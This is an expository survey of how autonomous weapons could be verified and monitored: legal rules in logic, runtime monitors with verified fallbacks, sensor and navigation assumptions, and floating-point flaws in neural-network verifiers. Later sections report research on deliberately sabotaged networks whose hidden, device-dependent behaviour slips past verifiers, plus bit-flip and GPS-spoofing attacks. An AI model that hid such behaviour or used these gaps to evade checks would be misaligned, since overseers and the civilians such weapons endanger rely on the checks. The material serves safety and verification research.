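Researchers have written German traffic rules on overtaking and safe following distances in temporal logic, according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025). Many of these rules concern measured quantities, unlike rules about whom a force may attack.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a military equivalent. Rules of engagement, targeting directives and mission plans would become legal clauses that a legal officer reviews and a machine enforces. For some classes of engagement, several officers' separate electronic locks would all have to return "allow", so that one compromised component could not authorize force. That condition would be easy to model check because it has the same form as the release rule. But the paper's example is a fictional search-and-rescue exercise, and the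 paper leaves lethal weapons to a later one.

The ASIMOV program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to develop benchmarks, rather than proofs, for the ethical difficulty of a military task and an autonomous system's readiness to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for the program. *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the program also intends to create an "ethical autonomy language" in which testers can describe the difficulty of a scenario.

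Arkin has returned to the subject with DARPA funding. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he, Wagner and colleagues say they cannot directly prove that a weapon acts ethically, so they break that claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by observations, many from simulated missions. The result is a score in which 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean the use does better than that minimum. Their example is the 2009 convoy, with the same hospital, apartment building and taxi. A proof of the release rule could serve as evidence for one of the smaller claims, but the overall score would still rest largely on simulation.

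### The undecidability argument

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use the halting problem to argue that no weapon's software can always make the moral choice. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could use it to build a second program that predicts whether any program it receives would stop when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, the second program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

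Englert and colleagues use the halting problem to construct a moral dilemma. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. A robot guard must detain her if the software could ever send a train toward workers on the track, and otherwise let her go. The robot can read all the code, and one choice is clearly right. But the software might take an input of *n* symbols, run another program for *n* steps, and endanger the workers only if that program stops within those steps. The software always finishes quickly, but to know whether any input is dangerous, the robot has to know whether the other program ever stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. Englert and colleagues conclude that any computer-controlled weapon will fail to recognize the moral choice in at least some cases. In their military version, drones inspect the autopilots of suspicious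 vehicles and must use deadly force if, and only if, the code is malicious.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to a machine that must judge every possible program on inputs of any length. The example weapon's engagement layer is a single program with at most 57,632 states, so a model checker can determine whether its release rule holds by checking every state. Even the railway problem becomes solvable if the inputs have a maximum length. With a limit of 20 bits, for example, there are 2,097,151 possible inputs, and the robot could run the software on each one. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial.

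Checking a bounded rule system is decidable because the system has a finite number of states. In practice, though, there can be too many states to check, as in the week-long attempt with three robot tasks.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) emphasizes a related consequence of the halting problem, that a machine cannot determine in advance whether it will find an answer or search forever. Designers can set a time limit for each decision and make the weapon hold fire if the limit passes. Indecision in the railway story keeps a possibly innocent engineer locked up, but when a weapon holds fire, the usual result is only that a target isn't attacked.

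Undecidability rules out a tool that could settle every property of every program. A government buying weapons doesn't need such a tool, because it can reject software that comes without a proof. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend requiring producers to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. They would prefer that nobody develop these weapons, and they worry that a government might excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable error. The undecidability theorem would not support that excuse for an engagement layer as small as this one.

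### Objections to governors

Other critics doubt that a governor can have the information it needs. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* discusses the ethics of weapons that cannot reliably recognize surrender. The example weapon's engagement layer has no input for surrender. If the crew of a radar vehicle stood beside it with their hands up, the weapon could still attack without breaking any of the rules that the engineers had proved it follows.

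Englert and colleagues also distrust the users of autonomous weapons, predicting that the most powerful users will want to program them to test the limits of the law without facing consequences. A governor offers little protection against this because it enforces whatever constraints its owner loads. An armed force could, for example, assign necessity level 5 to every target.

Arkin replied to critics in *Communications of the ACM* that the present level of civilian casualties is "utterly and wholly unacceptable". He says he does not favor lethal autonomous weapons, but he thinks that if wars continue, researchers should use technology to protect civilians better. On this view, a governor doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. But a proof that it follows its rules does not show whether it would reduce casualties, which is an empirical question.

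A governor that can only block attacks can still make a loitering munition more dangerous, because the munition can strike only once. If the governor blocks an attack on a radar next to a hospital, the weapon keeps searching and may later attack a bus that the recognizer has mislabeled. Without the governor, it would have destroyed itself at the radar. A reviewer would therefore have to compare whole flights with and without the governor, since a count of blocked attacks would not include what the weapon did afterwards.

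## Runtime monitors with verified fallbacks

The engagement layer determines when the example weapon may attack, but the neural flight controller still steers it. Runtime assurance can keep the weapon inside its square without a proof about that controller. A monitor compares the weapon's state with a limit and transfers control to a simpler, verified fallback before the weapon crosses that limit.

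### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, combines an unverified controller, a monitor, a verified fallback and a rule for switching between the two controllers. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the limits. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the fallback, if it took over there, would keep the vehicle in recoverable states from then on. If the example weapon is 50 meters inside the square and flying straight at the edge, its state is admissible but not recoverable, because the weapon can't turn in time.

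Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a switching rule that works in steps:

1. Take the command that the neural controller proposes.
2. Calculate the weapon's next state if it obeys.
3. If that state is recoverable, pass the command on.
4. If not, discard the command and use the fallback's.

If the weapon starts in a recoverable state, it stays in recoverable states, all of which are inside the square. If the monitor passes a command on, it has just checked that the next state is recoverable. If the fallback takes over, the next state is recoverable by definition. The argument doesn't depend on how the network chose its command, so it would hold even for a network that produced random numbers.

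The fallback is much easier to verify than the network because it has less to do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that it only has to maintain or restore safety. The example weapon's fallback has to turn and circle, but it doesn't have to find a radar.

| Part | What engineers must prove |
|---|---|
| Neural controller | Nothing about its commands, only that it cannot block or bypass the other parts |
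| Monitor | It catches every command that would lead to an unrecoverable state, allowing for sensor error |
| Switch | Exactly one controller steers at any time, and the fallback takes over within a stated delay |
| Fallback | From every recoverable state, it keeps the weapon inside the square |

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating-system fault crashes the monitor or the fallback, its guarantee no longer holds.

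Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that even the fallback can go unverified. In their design, the fallback keeps proposing complete escape plans, and the monitor checks each one during operation. If a new plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the monitor and on each plan ending somewhere safe.

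### How far from the boundary the monitor must act

An aircraft in a level turn at speed *v* and bank angle *β* follows a circle of radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *β*)

where *g* is 9.81 meters per second squared. At 50 meters per second and 45 degrees of bank, *r* is about 255 meters. (The 400-meter turn assumed earlier needs only about 32 degrees. Suppose that the fallback may bank more steeply.)

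A weapon flying straight at an edge needs one full radius before it is flying parallel to that edge. If the monitor and switch take half a second, the weapon covers another 25 meters before the turn begins. If the navigation receiver can be wrong by 30 meters, the weapon may be that much closer to the edge than the monitor calculates. The switch must therefore come at least

255 + 25 + 30 = 310 meters

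before the boundary. Even this assumes that the weapon reaches its full bank angle instantly. If it takes one second to roll to 45 degrees, the distance grows by about 28 meters.

Wind can add more. The weapon turns relative to the air, and a wind blowing toward the boundary carries the air along. To stop approaching the edge, the weapon has to turn past parallel, until its own motion away from the edge cancels the wind. If *w* is the wind speed and *θ* is the angle it turns through, in radians, then cos *θ* = −*w*/*v*, and the turn uses up

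*r* sin *θ* + *w* *r* *θ* / *v*

For a wind of 10 meters per second blowing toward the boundary, *θ* is about 1.77 radians, or 102 degrees, and the turn takes 340 meters. The half-second delay adds 30 meters because the weapon approaches at 60 meters per second. With the navigation error, the total is 400 meters. A wind of 20 meters per second in the same direction raises the total to about 500 meters, and a wind of 10 meters per second blowing away from the boundary lowers it to about 230 meters. A monitor set for calm air could therefore let the weapon cross the boundary by up to 90 meters in a moderate wind.

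Engineers often end the maneuver in a loiter circle as the safe state, so after the turn the fallback must also correct for wind to keep that circle in place over the ground. A weapon that simply holds its 45-degree bank completes a circle every 32 seconds, and a wind of 10 meters per second carries it 320 meters downwind in that time. Its next circle would cross the boundary.

The choice of maneuver also affects the distance. Hobbs and colleagues analyze an aircraft whose fallback always turns in the same direction. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary needs one turn radius, as in the example here. If it is flying parallel to the boundary and turns toward it, it needs two radii, or 510 meters for the example weapon before any margins. A fallback that picks the shorter turn needs less room, but engineers then have to verify how it picks.

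The monitor can compare the weapon's state with a region that engineers computed beforehand, or it can simulate the fallback's turn during flight. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a fixed region takes little computation to check but tends to be too cautious. The weapon would then turn back earlier than it needs to.

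### The F-16's collision avoidance system

The US Air Force has used the same principle on F-16s since 2014, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the path that a recovery maneuver would follow. If that path enters a safety buffer above the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

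Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. According to Air Combat Command, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in 103 flights during testing that ended in 2010. This is good evidence, but not proof, that a late switch to automatic recovery can work on a fast aircraft. The count of saves also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The system depends on outside data from GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

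According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refueling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

### Monitors on aircraft that AI flies

The X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, is closer to the example weapon because neural networks have flown it. The Air Current reports that its safety system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers showed in the late 1990s that the system worked, and they left its core unchanged when they installed AI in 2022. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said the system let "completely unproven robots" fly at no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

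The AI flew 21 missions before its first dogfights against human pilots in 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* quotes the program manager as saying that the pilots on board never had to take control from it. Breaking Defense (2024) reports DARPA's similar statement that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. These statements are better evidence for the AI than for the safety system, because a flight that needs no intervention doesn't test whether intervention works. A munition also has no safety pilot to take over.

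Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in more recent tests, in April 2026, the school tried rules that prevent autonomous aircraft from violating limits set by their users, similar to the edge of the square. The announcement gives no figures for how often the rules took effect or how well they worked. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in a parallel program, an AI agent flew 27 intercepts over eight flights using live infrared data.

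The Air Force is also developing uncrewed fighters called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on December 1, 2026, that one of them, the YFQ-42A, fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target in a test. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* says developers separate flight autonomy, the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft flying, from mission autonomy, which carries out tactics. They can then replace the mission software without changing the flight controls. This separation resembles Simplex, but it does not by itself provide a monitor or a switching rule.

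A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff on April 6, 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new design. The fault therefore seems to have been in the flight software, the layer meant to keep the aircraft safe.

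The example weapon's fallback could fail in a similar way. A level turn at 45 degrees of bank requires 1.41 times the lift of straight flight. If the weapon is heavier than its software assumes and can hold only 30 degrees, its turn radius is 441 meters. A monitor that switches to the fallback at 310 meters could then let the weapon cross the boundary by almost 190 meters, even though the proof about the lighter weapon is correct.

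### The ASTM standard

Developers of such systems can follow ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers uncrewed aircraft that contain functions developed outside the usual aviation safety processes, including machine learning. Besides the monitor, switch and fallback, it requires an input manager that checks data before the other parts use it. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

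The standard's most useful concept for a legal review is coverage, meaning the conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one fallback are both assured to work. Designers must ensure that users stay within those conditions. If the example weapon's proof assumes winds of up to 10 meters per second, a launch in a wind of 15 meters per second is outside its coverage. A reviewer can turn that wind limit into a restriction on use.

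F3269 also warns designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function. The monitor would still keep a weapon with a poor flight controller inside the square, but it might interrupt the controller so often that the weapon never completed a mission. If the fallback released control as soon as it had turned the weapon around, the network could steer straight back to the edge and trigger the maneuver again. Designers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until the weapon is well inside the square.

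### What a munition can safely fall back to

ASTM leaves designers to define what counts as a safe state. For most aircraft, that is controlled flight clear of obstacles. A flying munition carries explosives, so whether it is safe depends on what is beneath it.

The obvious first fallback for the example weapon is to turn away and loiter. This endangers nobody while the battery lasts, as long as the engagement layer cannot start a new attack. But a weapon that finds no radar in 30 minutes still has to come down somewhere, so reviewers should treat how it comes down as a normal effect of the weapon rather than a rare malfunction.

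Aborting a dive can spare civilians near the target but endanger others. If the weapon always breaks off to the right and a village lies to the right, a late abort takes it low over the houses. If it cannot climb again, it may hit a house.

The weapon could also neutralize itself by disarming its warhead and landing or crashing. A 20-kilogram weapon moving at 50 meters per second has as much energy as a one-ton car at about 25 kilometers per hour, easily enough to kill a person. The disarmed warhead still contains explosive, and civilians may find it. Detonating the weapon in midair leaves less explosive behind but scatters fragments. Detonation is probably better than a crash over an empty field and much worse over a market.

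Engineers can reduce these risks by making the fallback depend on location. A commander might list empty fields where the weapon may disarm itself and land. The monitor then needs a switching rule for the battery as well as the boundary. If the only listed field is in one corner of the square, the weapon could be 14.1 km away and need 283 seconds to get there, or almost six minutes in a headwind of 10 meters per second. Software can prove that the weapon will reach the field under these assumptions, but a person has to judge whether the field will be empty.

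Two fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that responds to the most urgent threat first, so an aircraft might leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground. That could be the wrong priority for a munition, because crashing in a field inside the permitted area may do less harm than flying on over a town outside it.

### Why distinction is harder to monitor than position

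A boundary monitor does not protect a school bus inside the square, and neither does a proof about the boundary. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar gap in simulated driving. When the researchers introduced faults into a car's high-level commands, safety checks on the vehicle alone did not keep its mission correct, so they added a monitor that checked whether the commands were admissible. A similar monitor for the example weapon could reject an attack near a listed hospital, but it would have to recognize a bus to reject an attack on one.

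Monitoring the boundary is fairly simple because the monitor compares a measured position with a line on a map. Most of the difficulty is in the fallback. For distinction, the fallback is easy until the dive begins, because the weapon can hold fire, and most of the difficulty is in the monitor. It needs its own way of perceiving the target, and engineers have no verified program that can tell buses from radars. If they did, they would use it as the recognizer.

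A second neural network could serve as the monitor, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each network mislabels one bus in 100. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel one bus in 10,000. If they fail on the same buses, perhaps because they were trained on the same photographs, the rate stays at one in 100. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the architecture to perception, notes that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to such correlated faults and that using different algorithms or types of sensor can reduce them. The example weapon might carry a receiver that detects radar emissions, since a bus emits none. However, a bus parked beside an active radar could confuse the weapon, and a lawful target that has switched off its radar would escape.

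Engineers can also add an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how much each image differs from the training images. The weapon holds fire if the score exceeds a threshold. If the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar vehicles, it will miss an average of two in a flight over 40 unfamiliar civilian vehicles. The recognizer might still give those two a low radar score, but if it doesn't, the detector won't prevent an attack. With a stricter threshold, the detector would miss fewer unfamiliar vehicles but reject more real radars under nets or mud.

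Testing can measure these error rates, but a proof would require engineers to formally define the set of unfamiliar images, which is as hard as defining the set of images that show a radar vehicle. If they defined "unfamiliar" as "above the detector's threshold", the property would be true by definition, and proving it would not establish anything about buses. The detector also may not help with the school bus, because the training images probably include buses, and a bus that looks familiar can still get the wrong label.

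### False alarms and the off switch

Concern about false alarms strongly influenced the design of Auto GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues report that its developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single unnecessary recovery, and they would then lose its protection.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and began to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can select smaller safety buffers for low flying or turn the system off, and the off switch made them trust it more. By the 1.5-second criterion, the example weapon's monitor would be a nuisance if it always used the 400-meter switching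 distance, because on a calm day it would turn the weapon back at least 90 meters, or 1.8 seconds, earlier than necessary.

The acceptable balance depends on how much harm each error does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with elevator doors, which should open at the slightest sign of a person because passengers can take the stairs. From a civilian's point of view, a distinction monitor should likewise stop an attack at the slightest sign that the target may be civilian. A force short of munitions may disagree. If the monitor wrongly stops one in five attacks on real radars, the force has to launch 25% more weapons to destroy the same number, which gives its commanders a reason to loosen the threshold or disable the monitor.

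The proof about the boundary covers only a weapon whose monitor is on and set as the engineers assumed. Reviewers therefore need to know who can change the settings and whether the weapon can launch with the monitor disabled. They should also ask what data the monitor records. Auto GCAS stores data about every automatic recovery, so engineers can study false alarms after the aircraft lands. A munition that hits its target destroys its onboard records, so engineers can study only the data it transmitted before impact.

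## Checking the assumptions about environment, sensors and hardware

The boundary proof depends on more than an active monitor, since it also assumes a certain weight and a limit on the wind. Every proof about a physical system has this form:

**If assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂, … and *A*ₙ all hold, then property *P* holds.**

A verifier checks only that the property follows from the assumptions. People have to find out whether the assumptions are true through measurement and inspection. If the wind is stronger than the proof assumes, the proof is still correct but no longer applies, so the weapon may or may not stay inside the square.

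Assumptions can also contradict each other. Suppose one part of the model fixes the weapon's speed at 50 meters per second, and another limits it to 45 in steep turns. No flight with a steep turn satisfies both, so a verifier could prove any claim about such flights. Engineers can guard against this by finding a record of a real flight with steep turns that satisfied every assumption.

### What the example weapon's proofs assume

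| Assumption | How it can fail in war | How the failure would show | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics: the weapon can hold a 45-degree bank | Ice, damage or a heavier warhead | Turns are wider than the model predicts | Flight-test engineers; the monitor in flight |
| Wind: at most 10 meters per second | A storm front arrives early | Speed over the ground differs too much from speed through the air | The commander before launch; the monitor in flight |
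| Sensor noise: no position reading is off by more than 30 meters | Vibration, heat or weak signals | Successive readings jump about | Test engineers |
| Calibration: the camera points where the software assumes | Rough transport or a hard launch | A marker at a known place appears elsewhere in the image | The maintenance crew |
| Navigation signals: present and genuine | Jamming or false signals | Jamming cuts the signal; false signals may leave no sign | Onboard comparison with other sensors |
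| Timing: a new steering command every 0.1 seconds | The processor overheats or has too many objects to analyze | Commands arrive late | A separate timer on board |
| Processor: it calculates as the verifier assumed | The factory substitutes another chip | The same test image gets a slightly different score | Acceptance inspectors |
| Compiler: it translates the source code correctly | A compiler bug or a changed setting | Often no sign until the program misbehaves | Software engineers |
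| Stored weights: identical to the verified ones | Radiation, failing memory or tampering | A checksum, a short number computed from the file, no longer matches | The weapon at startup; supply-chain auditors |

If each of these nine assumptions held on 99% of flights, independently of the others, all nine would hold on about 91%. The proof would not cover the remaining flights, though the weapon would probably leave the square on very few of them, because most failures would use up only part of a safety margin.

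### Positions, noise and calibration

Jamming is the easier navigation problem because the weapon can detect that it has lost the signal. Inertial sensors, which estimate position from acceleration, can take over for a while. If the accelerometer is wrong by a constant 0.01 meters per second squared, the position error after *t* seconds is about ½ × 0.01 × *t*² meters, which is 18 meters after one minute and 450 meters after five. Engineers could include this formula in the proof and have the weapon end its flight before the error grows too large.

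An enemy who broadcasts false signals can shift the reported position gradually. At one meter per second, the shift reaches 300 meters after five minutes. The inertial sensors may be wrong by 450 meters by then, so comparing their position with the reported one would not reliably expose the deception. The switching distance calculated earlier allowed for an error of only 30 meters, so the weapon could cross the boundary by up to 270 meters while recording its position as inside. The same shift could leave as little as 200 meters between a listed hospital and an attack, even though the engagement layer would correctly enforce its 500-meter rule on the false coordinates.

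Ordinary sensor noise can violate an assumption too. A proof usually needs a hard limit on the error, but engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which allows errors of any size. Suppose a proof assumes that the position error along one axis never exceeds 30 meters. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 meters, about 0.27% of readings will exceed the limit. At ten readings a second, a 30-minute flight produces 18,000 readings, so about 49 would violate the assumption. Engineers can average successive readings, use a wider limit, or accept a result that holds only with a stated probability.

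Calibration affects whether the system meets the perception contract described earlier, which allowed an error of 20 meters in a radar's position at distances up to 1,000 meters. If the camera has turned one degree in its mount, the calculated position of an object 1,000 meters away shifts sideways by 17 meters. That uses up most of the allowance, and the error from a two-degree turn exceeds it.

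### Rounding and the order of operations

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real numbers, but processors store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. A binary processor can't store one tenth exactly, for example. Suppose the engagement layer keeps time by adding 0.1 in each of its ten steps per second, using the common 32-bit format. After 30 minutes the clock reads about 1,799.7 seconds, so the time limit takes effect 0.3 seconds late. A proof that treated each step as exactly 0.1 seconds would have wrongly ruled out this delay. Counting the steps as whole numbers avoids the problem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors in converting numbers have destroyed a $370 million rocket and caused an air-defense missile failure that led to deaths.

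The order of operations also affects the result. In the 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0. If the processor subtracts first and adds 1 afterwards, the result is 1. A neural network adds up thousands of products in each layer, and graphics processors divide those sums among many units. Another chip, a software update or even another run on the same chip can change the order and therefore the result.

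*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was an early demonstration that such differences can invalidate certificates. Jia and Rinard tested 64 images on the same small networks, run in five standard ways, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an altered image that was inside the certified limits but received a different label. All five ways of running the networks failed at least once, and a faster method of calculation, which had the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the failures. They had adjusted the brightness of the images until the verifier only just certified them, so the failure rate for ordinary photographs would be much lower. But they warn against trying to fix the problem by certifying a slightly larger set of changes than necessary, because no one has shown how much extra is enough.

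Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write that they know of no verifier that is sound for a network as a device runs it, rather than only for the exact mathematical network. They tested eight verifiers on networks they had built with hidden behavior that depends on the device, and every verifier missed this behavior in at least two of the networks. One of the networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one level of numerical precision and 0.11% at another.

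These networks were sabotaged, so the result mainly concerns whether a buyer can trust a supplier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, compared honest and sabotaged networks. For three normally trained networks, his search found no test image whose certificate rounding could invalidate at the usual limits. He then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier was almost as accurate as before, and a formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For an altered classifier of small photographs, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

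### Tools that account for rounding

Murray's remedy extends the certificates, described earlier, that require the winning label's lead *m* to exceed *Kε*, the most that a change of size *ε* can shrink it. He adds a term *d*, which bounds the effect of rounding on every image in the set:

*m* > *Kε* + *d*

If *m* is 0.5 and *Kε* is 0.4, the image keeps its certificate only if *d* is less than 0.1. The table compares the resulting certified accuracy with that of ERAN, an older set of tools that also allows for rounding:

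| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The two tools certify different perturbation sets, so they are best compared by how much each loses to rounding. Neither loses anything when the numbers are 64-bit, but both fail to certify anything at 16 bits. This is a problem for small weapons, where short number formats save power and memory. Murray used a proof checker to prove his method correct, but he ran the experiments with a separate program that nobody has verified.

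According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, assumes exact arithmetic both in the network and in its own calculations, as do NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its own calculations. The ERAN tools account for rounding both in their own calculations and in the network, but the ones Szász and colleagues tested still missed two of the sabotaged networks because they didn't cover every precision and order of operations that a device might use. Murray's own theory doesn't cover hardware that departs from the standard rounding rules.

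Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the mathematical function. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong.

Rounding also affects refutations. In earlier years, the competition accepted a counterexample that missed the specification's limits, as long as the miss was within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The input must meet the specification exactly, and the organizers run it through the network with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the specification's limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its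 points, but the organizers can't use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still give different results on other software. The example weapon's engineers should therefore run every counterexample on the weapon's own processor.

Szász and colleagues think that a practical verifier would have to make strong assumptions about the device. They prove that interval bounds are sound if the device always performs its operations in one known order and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. A munition can meet this condition more easily than a data center, because its maker can fix the chip, the software version and the order of every sum, then check samples from the production line. A fixed order slows the computation, since it prevents some of the shortcuts that make graphics processors fast.

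### Whole-number networks and damaged weights

Jia and Rinard suggest quantization as another solution. A quantized network stores its weights and intermediate values as multiples of a fixed step, often as 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127. Adding whole numbers gives the exact sum in any order, as long as the total fits. A product of two such 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold any sum of up to 131,071 products.

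Engineers must verify the quantized network itself, because quantization moves each weight to the nearest step and so changes the function the network computes. Even if a proof shows that the original recognizer never scores a certain set of bus images above 0.88, the quantized version might score one above the attack threshold of 0.9. Murray notes that some tools can bound the difference between a network and its quantized version, though they assume exact arithmetic for both. In this example, a proven difference of at most 0.01 would be enough to keep the scores below the threshold.

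The weights can also change in the weapon's memory. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight turns 5 into −123. Flipping one bit of a 32-bit weight can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, large enough to overwhelm every other value in its layer. Radiation and faulty memory flip bits at random, while an attacker can choose which ones to flip. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers reduced a network's accuracy by up to 99% with a limited number of flips and no knowledge of the network.

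A robustness certificate covers changes to the image but assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't cover these faults. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains that a fault can also have wide effects, because image networks use the same stored weight at many places in the picture. The paper proves that verifying a ReLU network with varying weights is, in the worst case, as hard as deciding whether a polynomial statement holds for all real numbers, which is probably harder than verifying one with fixed weights. With fixed weights, the network consists of flat pieces that a verifier can examine one at a time. If weights in two layers vary together, the output contains their products, and the pieces become curved.

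The tools for this task are new. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang and Huang, 2025) presents a method that either proves that bit-flip attacks cannot succeed against a quantized network or identifies every vulnerable weight. Engineers could then store those weights in better-protected memory. *NNV3* (2026) cites ModelStar, a method published in April 2026 that calculates reachable sets under changes to a network's weights.

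Ordinary precautions will probably do more for the example weapon. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and a checksum detects most larger accidental changes. An attacker who replaces the weights can also replace the checksum, so protection against tampering requires a digital signature, which the attacker can't forge without a secret key. But if a supplier altered the weights before the engineers verified and signed them, as in Murray's experiment, the sabotaged network will still pass the signature check.

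### Cheaper proofs for conventional software

The monitor, the engagement layer and the navigation code are conventional programs, and AI has recently made proofs about such programs much less work. The usual benchmark for the work required before is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts that effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI is well suited to such work. If a language model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

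Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved properties of 123 open-source software libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. For 239 test programs built from the libraries, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed check, and it repaired some bugs along the way. The proofs assume a model of the processor and of the Linux operating system, and they don't rule out other kinds of bugs. Not crashing is a much narrower property than behaving correctly, so the comparison with seL4 exaggerates the savings.

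An operating system kernel offers a closer comparison. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. Even if both researchers worked every day, that is less than 0.6 person-years. Their proof covers the machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. They found 11 bugs in the kernel. They also found a bug in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor, which was one of the proof's assumptions.

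With these methods, a weapons developer could remove the compiler from the table of assumptions and show that the engagement layer's code matches the model the engineers checked. Timing is harder to verify. Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove that the system never produces a forbidden output, but not that it produces any output. A monitor that froze in flight could satisfy such a theorem, but the boundary proof requires the monitor to respond within half a second.

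Bugs can also remain in whatever the proof leaves out. A post on kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a file compression program with proofs for its compression and decompression. A 156-byte file could still crash it because nobody had verified the code that reads the file's header. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. For the example weapon, AI has helped least with these tasks. Easier proofs don't define what a radar looks like, and correct navigation code will still calculate the wrong position from false signals.

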